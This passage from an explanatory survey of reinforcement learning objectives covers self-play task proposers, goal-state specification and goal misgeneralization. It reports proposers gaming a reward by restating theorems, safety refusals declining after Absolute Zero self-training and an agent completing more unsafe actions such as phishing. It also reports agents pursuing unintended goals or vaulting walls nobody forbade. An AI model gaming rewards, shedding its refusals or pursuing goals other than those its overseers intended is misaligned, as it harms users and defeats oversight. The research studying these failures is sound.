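| Proposer rewarded for usefulness | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training the solver. Rewarding difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, although the solver-only version was run only once and the other two versions three times each. The extra gain from rewarding usefulness is fairly clear in coding but less certain in mathematics, where results varied by almost three points between runs.

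The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. These problems define what counts as useful, so someone who wanted a different skill would have to choose different ones. A second experiment, on proving theorems, shows why it matters that the proposer never saw the reference problems.

The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new theorem. The solver's proof served as the reference, so no human solution was needed. The easiest way to match the direction of a proof is to restate its theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, fewer than 1% were copies by round 40.

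The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap between the words and symbols of the two statements. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.09, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28. With this factor, the method proved as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method had only one run. As with the penalties for Alice, a person had to notice the loophole and write a term to close it.

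### Lower safety scores after self-training

Training on sound tasks can still change behaviour that no checker measures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues call such harmful changes "misevolution". They tested four models before and after Absolute Zero training. Three of the benchmarks measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen measures how often it refuses to write malicious software. Higher scores are safer in every column.

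| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

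All 14 scores fell. Taken alone, the smallest declines could be due to chance, since HarmBench has 400 requests and HEx-PHI has 300. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and its scores fell by six to nine points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

They found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer using tasks from an automatic curriculum. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on 140 test cases. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to block bots. Each category contained too few cases for its figures to be precise.

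These results don't establish that self-generated tasks caused the decline. Absolute Zero rewards a model for solving coding problems and never for refusing a request, which would also be true if people had written the problems. Shao and colleagues saw the decline even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and they cite earlier research suggesting that safety training is often shallow and easily lost. One would expect both if any long period of training on other tasks had this effect.

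To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train the same model for the same number of steps on human-written coding problems and then compare the safety scores. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training, which leaves the question open. Further training of any kind seems the simpler explanation, at least for Absolute Zero. Self-generation could still make the problem harder to manage, because developers have less control over the data and may not know what the model has practised.

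A short period of safety training afterwards raised the 7B Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to its original 64.0%. But a developer would add this training only after testing for the problem, which neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's would reveal.

### What people still write

Someone has to choose a subject and build a checker for it. Self-play has concentrated on mathematics and programming, according to a survey by Yu and colleagues, because those subjects already have reliable checkers. For writing or scientific research, people still have to decide what makes an answer good and check that a judge applies those criteria properly.

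Most systems also need examples to start from. Even the single prompt that Chen and colleagues used for programming specified the difficulty and the types of input and output. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of a model's proposed tasks with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of task there are. The best of four models scored 12.0 without examples, and the score rose to 29.1 when the prompts drew on a pool of 175 existing tasks.

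Someone has to design the proposer's reward function. That person chooses the preferred difficulty and the rules for a valid task, and may have to supply reference problems or a penalty for copying. These choices can serve thousands of problems, which saves a great deal of writing, but an error in any of them affects all of those problems. People also have to test the trained model for behaviour that the checker doesn't cover, including whether it still refuses harmful requests.

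## What a goal state leaves unsaid

A success test accepts any behaviour that reaches the goal. The more of a task a person can express as a goal, the less this matters. In principle, a goal can express anything a reward function can, but the proof relies on a kind of goal that nobody uses in practice.

### Turning any reward into a goal

Researchers usually treat goal-reaching as a special case of reinforcement learning, because "reach g" can be written as a reward of 1 at g and 0 elsewhere. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) proves the converse, that any problem with a reward function can be rewritten as a problem of reaching one goal.

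The construction starts by rescaling the reward r so that it always lies between 0 and 1. It then adds two states, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. From any ordinary state, the next step leads

- to success with probability (1 − γ)r
- to failure with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r)
- to wherever the original environment would have sent the agent, with probability γ.

The agent's only goal is to end in the success state. The discount factor γ becomes the probability that the episode continues, and the reward determines the probability of reaching that state if the episode stops.

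Suppose the reward is 0.7 at every step and γ = 0.9. Each step then leads to success 7% of the time, to failure 3% of the time and onwards 90% of the time. The chance of ending in success is

0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.9² × 0.07 + … = 0.07/(1 − 0.9) = 0.7

The ordinary return is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, so the chance of success is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. A policy that earns nothing for two steps and 1 per step after that has a return of 8.1 and succeeds 81% of the time. This relation holds for every policy, because a reward of r at step t adds γᵗr to the return and (1 − γ)γᵗr to the chance of success. The policy with the highest return is therefore also the most likely to reach the goal.

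The match is exact only if the new problem has no discounting of its own. An engineer who left a discount factor of 0.99 in the goal-reaching algorithm would in effect solve the original problem with γ = 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

Switching from rewards to goals loses nothing that a reward function can express, because the reward r can set the odds of reaching a success state in a new environment. But someone has to know r for every state and action to build that environment, so the conversion saves no specification work. A user can't point to the success state or photograph it, because it doesn't exist until somebody has written the reward function.

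Rescaling rewards into probabilities of success can also make learning harder. An ICLR blog post tested this on Cliff Walking, a grid where the agent must avoid a cliff, with rewards of 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere and −100 on the cliff. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.99 and 0. An agent that wandered forever without falling would end in success 99% of the time, and one that stayed at the goal 100% of the time. The learning algorithm has to detect this small difference by observing random endings.

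Q-learning on the original rewards soon reached the goal every time, while four goal-reaching algorithms trained on the converted problem had difficulty matching it. Hindsight relabelling made little difference, probably because practice at reaching ordinary squares doesn't help the agent reach the added success state. In River Swim, an agent has to keep swimming against a current to earn a large reward. Ordinary Q-learning did better than a goal-conditioned version on short rivers, but the goal-conditioned version did as well or better on long ones.

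### A vase on the way to the door

In practice, people choose goals from the states that an environment already has. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this relieves them of specifying rewards, because any state can fully specify a task. A state does so if the task is to bring about exactly that state, but most requests are looser in some respects and stricter in others.

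*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot whose owner sends it to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the owner forgets to mention it. If the goal specifies only the robot's position, reaching the door counts as success whether or not the robot breaks the vase.

Discounting makes this worse because it favours the quicker route. Suppose the robot needs six steps to reach the door through the vase and eight to go around it. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, breaking the vase gives a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and avoiding it gives 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so training favours breaking the vase.

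Shah and colleagues compare this to the frame problem from early AI research. A description of what should change also has to cover everything that should stay the same, which is a far longer list. People easily forget items on that list because they are already true.

The owner could try to solve this with a full-state goal, a complete description of the room with the robot at the door and the vase intact. But that description also fixes the hands of the clock and the position of everyone in the room, and the robot can't match it all without interfering with the clock and the people. Full-state goals are also harder to reach, as Vélez García and colleagues found with robot arms.

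Shah and colleagues tested an agent that shows what such interference might look like. The agent received a penalty for any departure from the room's original features, and this penalty works much like a full-state goal. When they added a toy train that ran along a track, the agent immediately broke the train, because that kept the train's location the same.

Some methods learn which differences between a state and the goal to ignore. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) trains a success test alongside the policy. The test measures how similar the state is to the goal in the aspects of the environment that the agent can control. *Dual Goal Representations* describes each state by how long it takes to get there from every other state. This description provably contains enough information to find the best route to a goal, and it can filter out changes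 unrelated to the agent.

Either approach might remove the clock while keeping the vase. But what an agent can control is different from what people care about. A robot that can step on a train can control where the train is, so the filter might well keep the train's position, along with that of a bystander the robot can push. A designer could instead set an acceptable range for each variable, narrow for the vase and wide for the clock, but would then have to consider every variable.

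### Tasks that are not end states

Many tasks concern what happens on the way to the goal state. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduced JaxGCRL, a widely used set of goal-reaching tasks, acknowledges that the goal-conditioned approach is infeasible for some applications because some aims are hard to express as a single state.

Suppose the arm that puts a block in a bin must never press on anything with more than 20 newtons. The final state looks the same whether the arm pressed with 5 newtons or 500. The designer can fix this by adding the highest force so far to the state and requiring it to be at most 20. Likewise, for a machine that has to pack 100 parcels an hour, the state can include the number packed in the past hour. Extra variables like these can turn many limits and rates into goals, but someone has to think of each one, and they give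 the agent more to learn.

Trade-offs, such as time against energy, are harder to express. Suppose a delivery van can take a route that lasts 30 minutes and uses 6 kWh, or one that lasts 35 minutes and uses 4 kWh. If the goal is only that the parcel arrives, discounting favours the first route, however expensive electricity becomes. A sensible choice depends on how many minutes a kilowatt-hour is worth. Shi and Knox designed their questions to find such exchange rates, and once the designer has one, the objective is a weighted sum again.

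Even "reach the goal" has two common meanings. In most goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the episode continues after the agent arrives, so the best policy reaches the goal and stays there. ICLR Blogposts contrasts this with shortest-path problems, where the episode ends on arrival and only speed matters.

Suppose one policy reaches the target after three steps but is moving too fast to stop and never comes back. Another takes ten steps and stays there. The table shows each policy's return under each rule, with γ = 0.9.

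| Policy | Episode ends on arrival | Episode continues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrives after 3 steps, then leaves | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Arrives after 10 steps, then stays | 0.35 | 3.49 |

A goal state doesn't specify whether the agent should stay there after reaching it, and which policy is better depends on that. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* therefore reports both whether the agent reached the goal at least once and how long it stayed nearby. The paper compared ten loss functions for contrastive learning. One based on DPO, a method for training language models on human preferences, was among the best on the first measure, but agents trained with it tended to spend less time near the goal.

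Fast arrival can also cause trouble when one goal is a step towards another. Some systems plan a series of intermediate goals and have a policy reach each one as quickly as possible. *A Tale of Two Goals* points out that some ways of reaching an intermediate goal can prevent the agent from continuing. For example, a robot might run through a doorway too fast to take the next turn. The paper proposes an objective that accounts for later goals as well as the current one. This needs no extra input from the user if the planner already supplies those goals.

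### How the humanoids reached their targets

Wang and colleagues trained deep contrastive networks without rewards. In their basic humanoid task, a simulated robot has to reach a point somewhere around its starting position, but the goal doesn't specify what gait it should use.

With four-layer networks, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 layers, it walked there upright. On average, four-layer agents spent about 13 of an episode's 1,000 steps near the target, while 64-layer agents spent 649.

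In this task, better training produced a more natural gait, probably because walking is a reliable way for a humanoid to get somewhere and stay there. But when a wall was in the way, the 64-layer agent struggled to get around it and collapsed. With 256 layers, some agents folded forward and launched themselves over the wall, while others sat on top and wriggled across.

Vaulting the wall is an ingenious solution if the wall was only there to make the task harder, but if it stood for a fence that the robot ought to respect, the agent broke a rule that nobody had specified. Wang and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with selected policies and don't report how common each one was, so the examples are evidence only that goals permit such movements.

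Hand-written rewards had a similar problem, since humanoids could earn a high reward for walking by hopping backwards. But a designer can add a term for posture or effort to a reward function. To do the same with a goal, the designer has to expand the goal or add something alongside it.

### Adding constraints

The simplest addition is a rule, such as a penalty for breaking the vase. An engineer could also train a separate safety policy and let it take over when the robot is close to danger. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance what counts as damage or danger.

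The rule also needs to apply during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error in a real room could break several vases before it learns to avoid them. Bastankhah and colleagues tried to keep their agent out of one room of a four-room maze during training by giving every state in that room the opposite of the goal's representation. Similarity to the goal acts as a contrastive agent's reward, so the reward in that room was −1, the lowest possible value.

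The agent avoided the room during and after training, and found other ways to reach the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues call these results preliminary. The researchers had to choose the room and override its representations, which amounts to writing part of the reward by hand. The override only discourages the agent from entering the room, so an agent might still cross it if the alternative were much worse. To protect a vase in this way, the designer would have to identify every state in which the vase is broken.

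A more general penalty could protect things that nobody thought to list. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the agent for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The agent is penalised for breaking a vase because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. It isn't penalised for the train's movement, because the train would have moved anyway.

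But many useful actions are also irreversible. In one environment that Shah and colleagues built, the toy train stops unless the robot gives it a new battery, and nobody replaces the used ones. Using a battery permanently removes some options, so relative reachability discourages it. If the instruction mentions only the door, the agent lets the train stop. If the instruction also mentions the train, the agent keeps it running only when the penalty is small.

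### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

Shah and colleagues propose inferring the missing preferences from the current state of the room. People have been acting in it, so its state is evidence of what they want. If the vase is still intact after people have used the room for years, its owner has probably been avoiding it.

Suppose the owner has crossed the room ten times, and an owner who didn't care about the vase would break it on 30% of crossings. If the owner doesn't care, the vase survives all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the owner cares and always walks around it, the probability is close to 100%. Finding the vase intact therefore favours the explanation that the owner cares by about 35 to 1. After a single crossing, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.

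Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for many possible preferences at once. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. For any set of weights θ, it calculates the probability of the observed state s₀ by adding up all the pasts that could have led there:

P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all possible pasts of P(past ending in s₀ | θ)

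It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, allowing for a prior assumption about which weights are plausible. The robot maximises these inferred preferences plus λ times the reward for its instruction, where λ sets the balance between the two.

The researchers compared RLSP with three alternatives in small grid worlds. The table shows whether each agent did what the owner wanted.

| Situation | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
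|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction includes the train | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, but the instruction omits the train | No | No | No | Yes |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from the owner's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

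RLSP did well in the battery task because one battery was missing and the train was still running, which suggested that the owner had been using batteries to run it. It also wrongly inferred that the owner disliked batteries, because that explanation fitted the evidence almost as well. The mistake did no harm in this task, but in another setting it might lead a robot to throw batteries away.

RLSP failed on the last task because the owner had no reason to go near the vase, so the intact vase wasn't evidence that the owner cared about it. The failure depended on the robot knowing where the owner had started. When the robot instead treated every starting position as equally likely, some of the owner's possible paths passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. Preferences that people never had a chance to act on remain a problem. For example, people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't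 put it there.

In the apple task, the robot saw apples in a basket and correctly inferred that it should pick more. Shah and colleagues note that such inference may be undesirable, since a robot could carry out the task it inferred instead of the one it was given.

The method also needs considerable human input. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a complete model of how the environment works. They also tuned λ for both RLSP and the penalties. To include a feature such as "number of broken vases", a designer must already have anticipated that vases might matter, although this is easier than deciding how much they matter.

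Someone also has to estimate how long people have been acting in the room. The robot learns little if the estimate is too short, and if it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but may misjudge what people want done. For instance, if the robot assumes the owner had 100 steps to pick apples and finds two picked, it may infer that the owner doesn't care much for apples.

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes Deep RLSP, a version that removes some of these requirements. It learns the features, and it samples likely pasts instead of considering all of them. One network predicts which action led to the observed state, and another predicts the state before that action. Repeating these two steps produces a simulated past. The algorithm then raises the reward for features common in the simulated past and lowers it for features common in the current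 policy's behaviour.

The researchers tried this on simulated robots, including a two-legged one called Cheetah. Given a single state from a running Cheetah, the algorithm learned to make the robot move forward, though not as well as training on the true reward did. Given a state in which the Cheetah was balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned a rough version of the balancing, with the head sometimes touching the ground. An earlier method, which learned from people's comparisons of video clips, needed 750 comparisons to make a Cheetah run.

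A goal-conditioned policy given the same running state would try to reproduce that position and speed. Deep RLSP treats the state as evidence of the behaviour that led to it, so one state can convey how to move as well as where to end up. However, the states included joint speeds, which made the inference easier.

These experiments don't test the vase problem on a larger scale, because the robot was imitating an agent with the same body and task. A household robot would have to infer the preferences of people, whose bodies differ from its own, and then pursue a different task. Lindner and Shah also doubt that their simple way of learning features and models would work on real robots.

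### When a plain goal beats a dense reward

Leaving things out can also be an advantage, because a dense reward may add preferences that the user doesn't have. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) make this case in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost. They compare the quadratic cost that control engineers often use, which grows with the square of the distance from the target, with a reward that is close to 1 near the target and close to 0 everywhere else.

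In the example of the arm and the high-sided bin, holding the block outside keeps it 10 cm from the centre, while lifting it in keeps it 20 cm away for eight steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of squared distance is 1,000 for holding and about 2,280 for lifting. The quadratic cost therefore favours leaving the block outside, by a wider margin than plain distance did.

Now suppose the reward at distance d is exp(−d²/2w²), a bell-shaped curve with width w. With w = 3 cm, holding the block outside gives a return of about 0.04, and lifting it in gives 4.3. The reward is close to zero at both 10 cm and 20 cm, so moving the block away for a while barely lowers the return.

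Lawrence and Mesbah prove a general relation between the two objectives:

log[(1 − γ) × goal return] ≥ −(1 − γ)/2 × quadratic cost

Here the quadratic cost measures distance in units of w. A low cost guarantees a reasonable goal return, but a high cost doesn't imply a poor return. For the arm that holds the block still, both sides equal −5.56. For the arm that lifts it, the left side is −0.84 and the right side is −12.7, so the quadratic cost makes the successful policy look much worse than it is.

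They also prove that, for a simple class of systems with random disturbances, the best goal-reaching policy achieves a strictly higher goal return than any controller designed for a quadratic cost. Goal return is the quantity that the goal-reaching policy maximises. The result shows that the two objectives favour different behaviour, but a user still has to decide which behaviour is preferable.

In one experiment, a controller had to swing up a two-link pendulum and balance it upright. The researchers trained it with the goal objective and with the quadratic cost, trying each with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. Only the goal objective with SOAP, the more advanced optimiser, kept the pendulum upright consistently. The quadratic cost with SOAP balanced it briefly. With Adam, the standard optimiser, neither objective worked well enough, so the choice of objective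 only partly explains the result. Training covered just 75 time steps, and the controller might not keep the pendulum up indefinitely.

The other experiment used a simulated chemical reactor, where the agent had to hold the concentration of a product at a target despite noisy measurements and uncertain reaction rates. Agents trained with the goal reward spent more time near the target when their training included this uncertainty. Agents trained with the quadratic cost performed about the same with or without it. Lawrence and Mesbah's explanation is that the goal reward is the probability of being at the target, given the agent's estimate of the reactor's state, so the agent has a reason to reduce its uncertainty as well as to move closer. The evaluation again measured closeness to the target with a bell-shaped score, which suits the goal reward.

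The designer of a goal reward like this one still has to choose its width, and can choose badly. If the width in the bin task were 30 cm instead of 3 cm, holding the block outside would earn 9.5 and lifting it in would earn 8.9, so the best policy would again leave it outside. A very narrow width is a problem too, because it makes the reward sparse.

The case for goals is strongest for tasks like the reactor, where being at the target is nearly all the user wants. Even there, the quadratic cost can include a term for control effort, such as the heat the cooling system must remove. The goal reward has no such term, so a user who pays for the cooling would have to add one.

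## Whether a trained agent pursues the goal it was given

Goal misgeneralization, the failure of the agent that followed a bot to the wrong spheres, can occur even when the goal is correct and complete. Training checks behaviour only in the situations that arise during it, where several goals may call for the same actions.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiments designed to produce this failure. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else, so the reward function correctly specifies the goal. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

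The trained agent reached the coin reliably until the researchers moved it to a random accessible place in each level. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour the first over the second.

Further tests supported "go right" over another possible explanation, "go to the wall". But the agent's second network, which estimates the return from each state, had learned a different substitute for the coin, assigning value to a location instead of a direction. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

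When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. This remedy is easy to apply, but a designer has to know to vary the coin's position. CoinRun already varied the layout of every level, which taught the agent to cope with new obstacles but left its goal ambiguous.

In other experiments, a mouse trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse kept relying on location when the cheese was scattered around the corner during training, until the scattering covered quite a large area. A different agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The designer might have wanted either lines or yellow things, but the training reward had never distinguished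 between them.

In the last maze task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing and the delay lowered its discounted return. The agent treated keys as an end in themselves, even though the reward function rewarded only opening chests.

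### Ordinary settings that create the wrong goal

Even the length of an episode can cause the problem. Shah and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the bot and the spheres, also trained agents in a small grid world with apples, monsters and shields. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield.

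One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. An agent that always preferred shields would have performed well in these episodes, even though they contained the evidence needed to learn the right goal, because apples earned a reward and shields never did. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster early on and then kept collecting shields in preference to apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

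An agent can also change its own situation. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. If trees had been unable to regrow from bare ground, it could never have recovered.

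The same failure can occur without any reward. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by the same researchers, says that it can affect any learning system and gives the example of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave Gopher ten sample conversations in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent with always asking at least one question.

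### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Designers could prevent many of these failures if they knew in advance which of the possible goals an agent would learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in 108 maze agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. The researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

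The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. If both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

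Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour over shape, so even this simple pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it. This suggests prediction is possible in principle, but their mazes used only a few colours and shapes, and in most real tasks nobody knows which features to include in such a model.

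### Goals that the agent can ignore

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, but the network learns to use that input only if it can't succeed without it. Suppose a robot arm learns to place a block using two commands, "bin" and "shelf", and the room contains only a bin when the command is "bin" and only a shelf when it is "shelf". A policy that ignores the command and places the block at whichever one is there will succeed every time. Once both are in the room, nothing in its training determines where the policy will put the block.

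*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studies a simple environment in which a user could specify some goals, but not others, through an input. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a second, hidden goal input.

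Hindsight relabelling should reduce the risk, because it pairs the same state with several goals, so a network that ignores the goal can't predict the results correctly. But relabelling covers only goals that the agent reaches. If the agent never puts a block on a shelf while a bin is in view, the relabelled data won't contain that case either.

Goals expressed in language raise the same question. An agent rewarded for reaching the cheese can't tell from the reward whether the cheese or the corner matters, whereas the instruction "go to the cheese" appears to make this clear. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis investigated whether written task descriptions could steer goal-conditioned agents towards the right goal. That depends on how much the description adds to what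 the agent can already see.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) sets a limit on this for robots that learn by copying recorded demonstrations. Let a be the action, v the camera image and ℓ the instruction. Then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the image indicates the right one 99% of the time, with the other nine equally likely. The right side is then about 0.11 bits, so a policy that ignores the instruction predicts the demonstrator's actions at most 0.11 bits worse on average. If the same image appeared equally often with all ten instructions, the limit would be 3.3 bits, and ignoring the instruction could make the predictions much worse.

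Experiments fit this account. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing language raised success by about 2.7 points on a benchmark where each scene identifies its task. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, success without language was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

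A high success rate on the first kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that robot models carried out the familiar task even when the instruction was empty or contradicted it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also describes a policy that ignored its instructions wherever the arrangement of objects predicted the task.

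### A robot that locates the object and reaches elsewhere

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside such a robot. They tested six models that take camera images and a written instruction, using five tasks in which an arm has to pick up a named object. First they swapped the positions of that object and another one, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, it closed almost exclusively at the named object's old position, where the other object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the named object in 42 of 200 episodes.

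The scene and the instruction were both associated with the old position, so either could have led the models there. To separate the two, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the place that the scene's original task required. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, although it was somewhere else in this one. These three responded to the instruction, but they used it to choose a memorised place rather than to find the object.

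π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. When Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image the model linked to the object's name, the moved object received 6.4 times the average attention. They then blocked each of the two routes by which an instruction can affect the arm. One goes through the image, where the model locates the named object, and the other goes straight from the words to the action.

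| Change to π0.5 | Episodes in which it reached the moved object |
|---|---:|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route from words to action blocked | 64 of 200 |

The first figure is lower than 42 because the researchers excluded cases in which the moved object lay at another task's training position. The model was using information about the object's location, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

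Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the model without retraining it. At each step, their method measures how each route changes the planned motion, then strengthens the image route's effect and removes the direct route's. On a larger set of tests with moved objects, the correction raised the rate of reaching the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%. It raised the rate of completing the task from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the robot still failed most of these tests. Success on the original tasks stayed about the same.

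### Why average performance can hide the wrong goal

Adding unusual cases to training works if the designer knows which cases to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for them automatically using regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the same environment. The method uses regret to choose mazes, much as CuSP used an estimate of regret to choose practice goals.

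Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to that corner gets the best possible return in those mazes. In the other 1% it falls short of the best return by at most 1, so its average loss is at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at this one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and the policy loses 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

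Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. A maze is revealing if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can lose more than C in return there, as measured by the right goal. Revealing mazes make up a share α of training, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If the share of revealing mazes later rises to β, that policy loses more than βC on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

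The alternative is to judge each policy by the mazes that suit it worst. An adversary, in practice a program, chooses the mix of mazes with the highest regret, and training looks for a policy that keeps this worst-case regret as low as possible:

minimise over policies π: the maximum over mixes of mazes Λ of regret(π, Λ)

Against the corner-seeker, the adversary would use only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, raising the regret from 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to 0.5. A policy that takes the shortest route to the cheese has a regret of 0 in every maze, so 0 is the lowest achievable value. If training stops within 0.02 of that value, the resulting policy has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mix, including any the agent meets later. This argument is essentially the whole proof of their second theorem, which guarantees that such a policy loses at most ε after any change in the mix.

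The guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. If parts are hidden, even the best policy may have some regret, and the bound loosens by that amount. The bound also loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mix. Most importantly, getting within 0.02 is far harder here than with average return, because a policy has to do well in every maze. The theorem describes the policy that training should find but doesn't show that any existing algorithm will find it.

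### How often the search works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real algorithms in three kinds of grid maze. In the first, cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests task. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on revealing mazes.

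With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest tasks until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total. In the dish task, 1% was enough. The 2% that had worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

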